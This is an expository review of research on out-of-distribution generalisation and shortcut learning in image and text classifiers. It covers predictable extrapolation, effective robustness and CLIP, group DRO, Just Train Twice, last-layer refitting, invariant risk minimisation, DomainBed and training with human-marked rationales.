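Image classifiers tend to behave differently from these small networks. As Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, their outputs often move towards a fixed value as the inputs become less familiar. That value is close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input at all:

$$c^*=\arg\min_{c}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(c,\,y_i)$$

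With cross-entropy loss, $c^*$ is the share of each class in the training data. If there are ten equally common classes, the network's predicted probability for each drifts towards 10%.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar new data was by training a small classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to $c^*$. The trend held across three loss functions and eight image and text datasets. In networks that also predicted their own uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty grew, as the constant solution requires, which suggests that the outputs were not simply shrinking.

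This happens because, after training, each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, the ones along which the training examples vary. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks the group examined, the biases alone produced an output close to $c^*$.

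These results are consistent with the straight-line behaviour. Rocha and colleagues point out that class probabilities cannot grow without limit and that many image networks rescale their internal signals, while a plain network that predicts a number has neither restriction. They also warn that a plausible average may be more dangerous than a wildly wrong number, because people are less likely to suspect it.

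Developers can choose a network's default output for unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each option in a ten-class task, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. If the network couldn't see the image, the expected reward for naming any class would be $0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$, so abstaining is the best default. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained on such images, and earned much less. The developers had to specify the penalty for a mistake, but didn't have to identify unfamiliar images in advance.

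The drift tends to occur but has exceptions, including images altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues cannot yet say when to rely on it. It probably offers little protection against shortcuts, because a familiar background can produce a strong signal for the wrong class, as when a waterbird appears on land.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022) studied missing combinations in *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*. They trained a ResNet on some pairings of object and viewing condition, such as a type of car and an orientation, and tested it on the rest. Every object and condition appeared in training, and the number of training images stayed the same regardless of how many pairings the images covered.

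When training covered 20% to 40% of the pairings, accuracy was 20 to 70 percentage points lower on new pairings than on familiar ones, depending on the dataset. With about half covered, the gap was 10 to 50 points. Even with 80% to 90% covered, it exceeded 10 points on two of the four datasets. The amount of data was constant, so the improvement came only from the greater variety of pairings.

Training for ten times as long also helped. Accuracy on new pairings often kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off, with a gain of 22 points in the best case. However, the researchers chose the training settings by testing on unseen pairings in a separate trial, which a developer without such images cannot do.

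Covering every combination soon becomes impossible. The car images vary in type, orientation, elevation, colour, location and time of day. These factors make 45,000 combinations, but the training set had only 3,400 images. A learner that treats orientation and type as separate factors needs far fewer examples, because it can generalise to combinations it has not seen.

### Learning one dimension at a time

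People can recombine what they have learned in this way, though not always. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) asked participants to drag a pirate to a hidden location indicated by a coloured shape. Five colours and five shapes made 25 cues. In the grid version, one feature determined the column and the other the row. In the polar version, one determined the distance from the centre and the other the angle. Each of the 14 rounds gave feedback on the same nine cues, then tested the other sixteen without feedback.

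The first experiment varied which nine cues received feedback. In the aligned condition, they formed one row and one column of the grid, so only one feature changed at a time. In the misaligned condition, they formed the two diagonals, so both features changed together. Both sets contain every colour and every shape, so someone who knows that each feature controls one coordinate could place all 25 cues from either set. The second experiment always used one row and one column, but showed the cues either in random order or in blocks, with one line completed before the other.

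The table shows the share of people and networks that generalised. They counted as generalising if, in the second half of the experiment, their answers on untrained cues fitted the correct locations better than random guessing.

| Condition | People | Standard networks | Networks with gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, aligned | 75% | 0% | 83% |
| Grid, misaligned | 34% | 39% | 52% |
| Polar, aligned | 84% | 0% | 90% |
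| Polar, misaligned | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| Grid, in blocks | 81% | 2% | 81% |
| Grid, random order | 60% | 0% | 75% |
| Polar, in blocks | 92% | 21% | 84% |
| Polar, random order | 80% | 23% | 72% |

Overall, 72% of people and 11% of standard networks generalised. People did better with aligned cues and with blocks, although in the polar version the differences in the share who generalised fell just short of statistical significance. The standard networks learned the nine training cues in every condition but did not benefit from blocks. Their outputs could move the pirate sideways, up and down, outwards or around the centre, so many mappings fitted the nine cues, which is another case of underspecification.

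The networks in the last column had a second set of weights that acted as gates on the connections between inputs and outputs. All the gates started closed, and a gate opened when its input and output repeatedly changed together from one trial to the next. For example, if only the colour and the horizontal position change together, the gate between them opens, and the network learns that link separately from the rest. The mechanism did poorly on the misaligned polar cues, on which most people succeeded.

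Ordering the examples is therefore an easy way to guide a learner, but the learner needs some way to use the order. The empirical risk is the same in any order, and developers normally shuffle their data. Dekker and colleagues also compared people and networks with very different histories. More than half the participants laid the cues out in a grid when asked to arrange them before the task began, while the networks were small and started from scratch. The table also leaves out the 127 of 605 recruits who failed a test on the training cues. A large pretrained model might do much better than these networks.

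### Effective robustness

If missing coverage is the problem, collecting more varied data is the obvious remedy, and it may make human guidance unnecessary. To test this, one has to separate robustness from general accuracy, since a better model usually does better on shifted data too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure called effective robustness:

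$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$, a curve fitted to ordinary models, gives the expected shifted accuracy for a given standard accuracy. If models with 80% standard accuracy usually score 68% on the shifted data, one that scores 72% has an effective robustness of 4 percentage points.

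Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques meant to increase robustness had no effect on natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs, even if they worked against artificial noise or blur. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On one new test set, the best models trained on extra data scored 1 to 2 points higher than their accuracy on the original test set predicted. Some models trained on a hundred times more data showed no such gain. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one scored slightly below its predicted accuracy and the other about a point above. *ODP-Bench* found that methods for predicting a model's accuracy without labels also mostly work on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

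### CLIP and the variety of its training data

CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions. It lost only 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's own, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. Its accuracy also fell much less than theirs on sketches and on objects photographed from odd angles.

CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes one by one:

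- **Size of the training set.** Earlier studies had shown that randomly discarding training images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
- **Captions during training.** Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on images and text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Neither was more robust than the other, and both fell far short of CLIP.
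- **Wording at test time.** CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Changing the phrases altered accuracy a good deal, but brought no real gain in robustness.
- **The loss function.** Models trained on ImageNet with similar losses had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation was the source of the images. In a further experiment, the group trained a network on 15 million varied Flickr photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. It averaged 18.8% accuracy on the shifted test sets, compared with 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and the two had about the same effective robustness.

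The captions still mattered indirectly, because they allowed CLIP to be trained on a huge variety of images that nobody had labelled by class. In this sense CLIP relied on a great deal of human guidance that people had already written for other purposes.

Fang and colleagues did not vary diversity by itself and measure the result, so the case for variety rests partly on ruling out other explanations. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. The baseline curve also comes from models trained on ImageNet, which have an advantage on the ImageNet test set because it is in-distribution for them. CLIP lacks that advantage, which may partly explain its smaller drop on other test sets. Fang and colleagues mention earlier work in which effective robustness declined steadily during fine-tuning, which fits this reading.

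Another possibility is that CLIP's training data already contained images much like those in the test sets. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are, then training new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy, so close matches cannot account for most of the effect. The test does not establish whether CLIP generalises to styles absent from its training data, because drawings that resemble no particular test image could still teach a network what drawings look like.

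### Human annotations or more varied video

*MLLM-as-an-Annotator* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) compares human guidance with broader data in Qwen3-VL-4B, a current model that answers questions about video. Its method for training the model needs no human annotations. One copy of the model processes raw video and generates a question, an answer and a description of the evidence. Another copy checks whether the description leads to the same answer. The model being trained receives only the video and the question, and learns from the copy that has the evidence.

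A second version used human annotations instead of generated ones. Few video datasets include written evidence, so this version used two datasets, while the automatic version used raw video from four. The figures are scores on the benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Original model | Human annotations | Automatic annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes (inside the annotated domains) | 34.8 | 49.4 | 38.9 |
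| MVBench (partly inside) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| Average of eight others (outside) | 48.1 | 51.1 | 52.0 |

Training with human annotations scored 10.5 and 2.1 points higher inside the annotated domains, but 0.9 points lower outside them. Kim and colleagues conclude that training without annotations generalises better across domains.

The evidence for this is thin. Almost all of the 0.9-point difference comes from a single benchmark about video quality, where the version with human annotations scored 40.8, below the original model's 44.7. On the other seven outside benchmarks, the two versions were within about 0.2 points of each other on average. The comparison also changes both the source of the annotations and the variety of the videos. When Kim and colleagues restricted the automatic method to the same two datasets, its average over all ten benchmarks fell from 51.9 to 50.8. The average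 with human annotations works out at 52.4, so they were better overall on the same videos, though this average includes the two benchmarks that favour them. However, human annotations are expensive and exist for few kinds of video.

### Information that no training supplies

Training data leave some gaps however broad they are. In the position paper *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) argue that large pretrained models need to act as well as train. They define a "parameter coverage ceiling", which limits a model to inputs for which some practically reachable setting of its parameters gives an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$, a chosen error tolerance. A question about yesterday's news lies beyond the ceiling because no adjustment of the parameters can supply a fact missing from the data.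 They also place exact calculations with long numbers beyond it, but for this they rely on experiments from 2023 and an informal argument.

Their proposed agent would first work out whether an input is unfamiliar, and in what way. It would then choose a response, such as searching for documents, using a calculator, splitting up the problem or asking a person, and check the result before answering. Wang and colleagues concede that such systems fail in new ways, and that they complement better training instead of replacing it. They also prove that outside resources extend what a system can handle, but acknowledge that this result is true by construction. The paper contains no new experiments.

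The argument is convincing for missing facts but less so for shortcuts, because the agent has to detect that something is wrong before it looks anything up. A model that identifies a bird by its background may assign high confidence to its answer. Accuracy predictors fail on natural shifts, which suggests that detecting the error is the hardest step.

### Shortcuts shared by all the data

Training on broad data removes a shortcut only if some of the data contradict it. A shortcut that gives the right label in every source also gives it in any mixture of those sources. This fits the finding that more images from the same source do not raise effective robustness.

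Medical images show both cases. The metal tokens in chest X-rays differ between hospitals, so pooling scans from many hospitals should make the tokens less useful for predicting the diagnosis. But if dermatologists everywhere mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, photographs from more clinics will mostly add more examples of the same shortcut. Photographing the lesions before anyone marks them would remove the shortcut, but only someone who already suspected the ink would think to do this.

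## Labelling groups and environments

Someone who suspects a shortcut can label each training example with the feature behind it. In the Waterbirds dataset, this means recording whether each background is water or land. The background and the class together give every image a group label, such as "waterbird on land". Training can then give the rare groups more influence. The trained model receives only the image, so nobody has to label the backgrounds of new photographs.

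### Group distributionally robust optimisation

ERM minimises the average loss, so a group's influence depends on its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,\text{in group}\,g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

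Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Training on the single worst group at each step is unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore gave each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and solved an equivalent problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Training alternates between two steps. It first raises the weights of the groups with high losses,

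$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. It then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.

The table works through one weight update on Waterbirds. The losses are invented, and $\eta=1$ makes the change easy to see.

| Group | Invented loss $L_g$ | Weight before | $q_g e^{L_g}$ | Weight after |
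|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.13 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.238 | 0.51 |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.615 | 0.25 |
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.11 |

Waterbirds on land now have about half the total weight, spread over only 56 images, so each image counts about 280 times as much as one of a landbird on land. Once the loss for waterbirds on land falls below that for landbirds on water, the updates start to favour landbirds on water. The extra calculation adds less than 5% to the training time.

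A simpler option is to give all the groups equal weight throughout training. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, this reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. On the sentence-contradiction task, equal weights did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

Group DRO achieves this only if something prevents the network from memorising its training data. With standard settings, the networks classified almost every training example in every group correctly, so all the group losses were close to zero and group DRO had little to improve. In hair-colour classification, its worst-group accuracy was no higher than ERM's.

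Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or penalised large parameters far more heavily than usual. With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but ERM fell to 21.3%. A network that can't fit every example must make some errors, and ERM makes them in the small groups, where they hardly affect the average. Networks also overfit small groups more, and adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss to allow for this raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, while its average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

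### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Labelling the 4,795 images of Waterbirds is a small job, but the hair-colour dataset has 162,770 training photographs, and labelling the toxic-comment dataset means checking each comment for mentions of eight demographic identities.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, reduced the cost by using group labels only in the validation set, the held-out examples with which developers choose settings such as the length of training. The method first trains a network by ERM for a limited time and collects the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. It then trains a second network from the start, counting each example in $E$ several times:

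$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut early, so that its errors, $E$, are mostly examples that contradict the shortcut. On Waterbirds, $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of $E$ but 1.2% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ERM in the same experiments. Across four datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

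Which individual images are in $E$ hardly matters. Replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. The benefit therefore comes from changing the balance of the groups, not from anything special about difficult images.

The method still needs group labels to choose its settings, including $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% when Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the settings by that measure, but 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy. A validation set of 119 labelled images was enough to reach 86.9%, although a set half that size gave 76.0%.

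### Refitting the last layer

An image classifier can be divided into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a last layer $W$, which computes the class scores as weighted sums of those numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting, which changes only the last layer:

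1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Make a small dataset $B$ with equal numbers from each group, by keeping all of the smallest group and a random sample of the others.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to $B$, leaving $\phi$ unchanged:

$$\min_W\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell\big(W\phi(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

The penalty $\lVert W\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In the main experiments, $B$ came from the validation set. The researchers fitted the layer to ten random samples and averaged the weights. Fitting a last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with more than a million images.

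Kirichenko and colleagues compared the method with published results for the others. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
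| Last-layer refitting | Validation set, to fit the layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The ERM figure for Waterbirds is unusually high. In other experiments it was between 60% and 73%, typically about 65%, so the measured benefit of group labels depends partly on how well the baseline was tuned. Differences of a point or two between the best methods also mean little, because label errors can shift scores by more than that. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, mention that the dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. Correcting the labels raised group DRO's score from 90.6% to 94.1%.

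Last-layer refitting and Just Train Twice need the same labels, but refitting makes better use of them because it trains on the labelled examples and also uses them to choose settings. Qiao and colleagues' method instead uses the labels to estimate how giving more weight to each unlabelled example would change the last layer, and thus the loss on each labelled group. It then gives more weight to the examples that help the worst groups. Its worst-group accuracy was on average 1.0 point higher than that of the best earlier method using the same number of group labels.

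### Learned but underused features

Refitting the last layer cannot create new features. Its success therefore implies that the network had already learned to recognise the birds during ordinary training, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of an ERM network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. Even for a network that had seen no mismatched images in training, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which might explain why they had good bird features.

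The researchers also trained networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which was the shortcut, and a harder picture in the bottom half, which was the core feature. When the shortcut matched every training label, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on their worst group. A refitted last layer could still classify the bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. If even 1% of the training images contradicted the shortcut, refitting worked for the cars and trucks too.

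Simplicity bias and gradient starvation can therefore leave a network with a usable core feature that its last layer gives little weight. In more extreme cases, the core feature is missing or too weak to recover. For instance, refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with scrambled textures raised the share of its decisions that followed shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

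The quality of the first stage also matters. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) refitted the last layer on features from a deliberately simple training setup and got 81.2% on Waterbirds. They also used a different evaluation set, so the simple setup may not be the only reason their result differs from 92.9%.

### Invariant risk minimisation

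Sometimes nobody knows what the shortcut is, but the examples come from several known sources, such as hospitals or countries. Researchers call these environments or domains. Recording the source of each example usually takes much less work than labelling its contents.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to use such labels to find features for which one classifier is the best in every environment. Let $R_e$ be the risk in environment $e$, $\Phi$ the part of the model that computes features, and $w$ the classifier that uses them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

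$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar w$ would do better in any environment with the same features.

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels in photographs, half from each of two countries. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of photographs from one country and 80% from the other. A feature of the animal's shape gives the right answer 85% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only the background should be 95% confident in the first country and 80% confident in the second, so no single background classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses only the shape feature should be 85% confident in both countries. IRM therefore keeps the shape feature and discards the background, even though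 the background is more accurate across all the photographs (87.5% compared with 85%).

Which models satisfy the constraint is difficult to characterise in general, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. In this version, $\Phi$ computes the score itself and $w$ is a single number that multiplies the score, fixed at 1:

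$$\min_\Phi\;\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

If the derivative is not zero, scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in that environment, so the current classifier is not optimal there. In the example, a classifier trained with ERM on the background alone would predict with 87.5% confidence. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative is then about $-0.146$ in the first country and $+0.146$ in the second. These cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM leaves the classifier as it is. The penalty squares the derivatives before adding them, so they do not cancel.

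IRM can only reject a shortcut whose strength differs between the environments. If the background matched the animal in 95% of photographs from both countries, both derivatives would be zero and IRM would keep using the background to predict the animal.

Even when the environments differ, a small penalty in training guarantees little about new environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for a simplified model of the data, a predictor can match the ideal invariant one on almost all the training data and have a very small penalty, yet behave like an ERM predictor on most of the test data. This can happen when the test environment is far enough from the training environments.

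*Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes the goal of IRM as relying only on correlations that are the same in every environment and treating the rest as spurious. The goal itself can also make predictions worse, because a correlation that varies can still be informative. In the household records, for example, restricting models to causal variables made them less accurate.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, later tested it against ordinary training. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each divided into domains. One dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each dataset, they trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They compared nine methods, with 20 random settings each, and repeated the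 whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains. IRM averaged 66.0%, and group DRO, with domains as its groups, averaged 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of the features similar across domains, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM by more than a percentage point on average with any of the three ways they used to choose the settings. They suspect that ERM did better than in earlier studies because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned it carefully.

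Results on one DomainBed dataset, coloured handwritten digits, suggest why IRM did not do better. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when settings were chosen using the training domains, but IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when settings were chosen using data from the test domain. So some settings made IRM work much better than ERM, but choosing settings using the training domains did not find them.

More recent work, including the 2025 comparison by Reddy and colleagues, has not overturned the general result. Unsuitable benchmarks or hidden confounders could still explain it.

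Domain labels contain much less information than group labels, so the results on DomainBed are compatible with those on Waterbirds. A domain label such as "sketch" gives only the source of an image, while the group label "waterbird on land" identifies the shortcut and marks an image in which it gives the wrong answer. Group DRO can use that information to discourage the network from relying on the shortcut, but giving more weight to sketches does not identify which features the network should ignore in a cartoon.

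### Shortcuts and groups that the labels miss

Every method that uses group labels requires someone to know the shortcut in advance. Even Just Train Twice needs validation examples labelled by the shortcut. If a dataset has a second shortcut that nobody has noticed, high worst-group accuracy on the known groups is no evidence that the model avoids it.

Group DRO's guarantee also holds only if each group contains the same kinds of images in training and testing. Jo and colleagues tested the method without this condition on the hair-colour dataset, using blond men without glasses for training and blond men with glasses for testing, as the images in that group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual data. Their own method also trains the last layer on features altered slightly to raise the loss, and allows larger alterations in smaller groups. It reached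 72.1%, still well below its 90.4% on the usual data.

Group DRO cannot give weight to a group that is absent from the training set. Last-layer refitting may still work, since networks trained without mismatched images had learned good bird features, but its second stage needs some images of the missing group. Liu and colleagues propose naming the broader category instead of labelling groups. For the harsher Waterbirds dataset, this category is "bird", which the labels do not specify. Their method uses CLIP to find the parts of each image that match the category name and trains the classifier to rely on features from those parts.

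Group labels can also be useful after training. Octadion and colleagues studied prediction sets, which list one or more classes and should include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. In one setting, an ordinary model's sets contained the right class for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. The researchers then calculated a separate confidence threshold for each group, which brought the worst group's rate close to the target whichever training method they had used. However, in a two-class task, a set that lists both classes is always right but uninformative. Group-robust training still tended to make the sets smaller. To use the separate thresholds, someone must also label the background of each new image, or a model must predict it.

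### Finding groups automatically

Several methods from 2026 try to do without group labels. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) first use CLIP to group similar images within each class. On Waterbirds, the clusters mostly separate images by background, although the program isn't instructed to do this. They then fine-tune an image generator to produce pictures typical of each cluster. They use it to double the size of the training set, adding more pictures for the rarer clusters, and train a network on the result by ERM. Finally, they generate a small set balanced across the clusters and refit the network's last layer on it.

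SAGE reached 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 85.7% on hair colour. These scores are about 2 and 3 points below group DRO, but higher than Just Train Twice, which uses labelled validation data. On a third dataset, MetaShift, SAGE reached 79.1%. Its reported gains over the best earlier methods that use no group labels are up to 7.7 points. However, it relies on CLIP and an image generator, both trained on captioned images.

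*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) finds groups from the model's own errors, as Just Train Twice does, but builds them into the network. After a first round of training, the examples the network got right go to an "easy" branch for their class and the others go to a "hard" branch. Training continues with the branches as the new labels, and the split can be repeated. The final model predicts both the class and the branch, so a user can see which images it treats as exceptions. Worst-group accuracy was close to that of the best existing methods.

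Garg and colleagues also calculated how well errors should identify the examples that contradict a shortcut. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples that follow the shortcut, and suppose the first model's answers agree with the shortcut except in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The share of its errors that contradict the shortcut is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

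With $\rho=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, this share is 72%, although such examples make up only 5% of the data. The share can be lower in practice. In the Waterbirds error set from Just Train Twice, it is about 46%. Most of the other errors were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set.

Automatic discovery works best when the shortcut is easy to see and the model learns it early. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. In photographs of skin lesions, where the shortcut is a coloured patch on the skin, the hard branches captured only 47% of harmless lesions without a patch. SAGE's clusters were also less accurate on MetaShift than on the other two datasets. A rare cluster may reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead of a shortcut.

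These methods also need some training examples that contradict the shortcut. If every waterbird is on water, the network's errors cannot show that the background is misleading. Clustering the waterbirds may separate those on oceans from those on lakes, but it will not find a group on land.

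## Marking which parts of an input matter

A group label records that an image shows a waterbird on land, but not which pixels belong to the bird. A person can provide that information by outlining the bird. In a film review, they can highlight the words that make it favourable. Researchers call these markings rationales, or masks if they cover an area of an image. Training can then penalise the model for relying on the irrelevant parts of the input. Unlike methods based on group labels, this can work even if no training example contradicts the shortcut.

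### Right for the right reasons

To penalise a model's reliance on a pixel, the training program has to measure that reliance. The usual measure is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each number in the input. For a pixel, it gives the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. A saliency map is an image that highlights the most influential pixels.

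Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty on the input gradient to the loss. Let $m_{id}$ be 1 if a person has marked feature $d$ of example $i$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. In a slightly simplified form, the loss is

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,d}\left(m_{id}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_i)}{\partial x_{id}}\right)^{2}+\beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

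The first term is the ordinary loss, the second penalises sensitivity to the marked features, and the third is weight decay, which discourages large parameters. An example without a mask adds nothing to the second term. The loss does not reward large gradients on the relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

A linear model with two features shows the effect. As in the earlier example of margins, let the core feature be $y$ and the shortcut $3y$ in every training example, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The gradient with respect to the shortcut is $w_2$ for every input. If a person marks the shortcut as irrelevant, and $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the gradient penalty relative to weight decay, the smallest penalty that gives every example a margin of at least 1 comes from

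$$\min_{w_1,\,w_2}\; w_1^2+w_2^2+\lambda w_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1+3w_2\ge 1,\qquad\text{which gives } (w_1,w_2)=\left(\frac{1+\lambda}{10+\lambda},\,\frac{3}{10+\lambda}\right).$$

With $\lambda=0$, the weights are $(0.1,0.3)$ as before, and reversing the shortcut gives a margin of $-0.8$. With $\lambda=90$, the weights are $(0.91,0.03)$ and the margin after reversal is $0.82$, so the model's answer is right. For a shortcut of size $b$, the answer after reversal is right only if $\lambda$ is greater than $b^2-1$. Here that threshold is $8$, where the margin after reversal is zero.

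Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because held-out data usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss.

One test of the method used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. With masks over the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, which matched the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

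These masks took no extra work to make, because the program that added the squares also recorded their positions. On another artificial dataset, where two rules fitted the labels, the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, made it learn the other rule. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some of the masked images.

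### Correcting a model's explanations

A person can also draw masks after seeing what a trained model relies on. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a two-step loop called explanatory interactive learning. First, the program shows the user examples with the model's answers and saliency maps, and the user marks any features that the model uses improperly. The developers then update the model with these corrections.

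The loop is most useful when the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The user then has to correct the explanation and return it to the model, according to *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025). For example, a doctor might notice that a network recognises pneumonia from the metal token in an X-ray, and mark the token as irrelevant. The map can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, and the doctor only has to mark images where the explanation is wrong.

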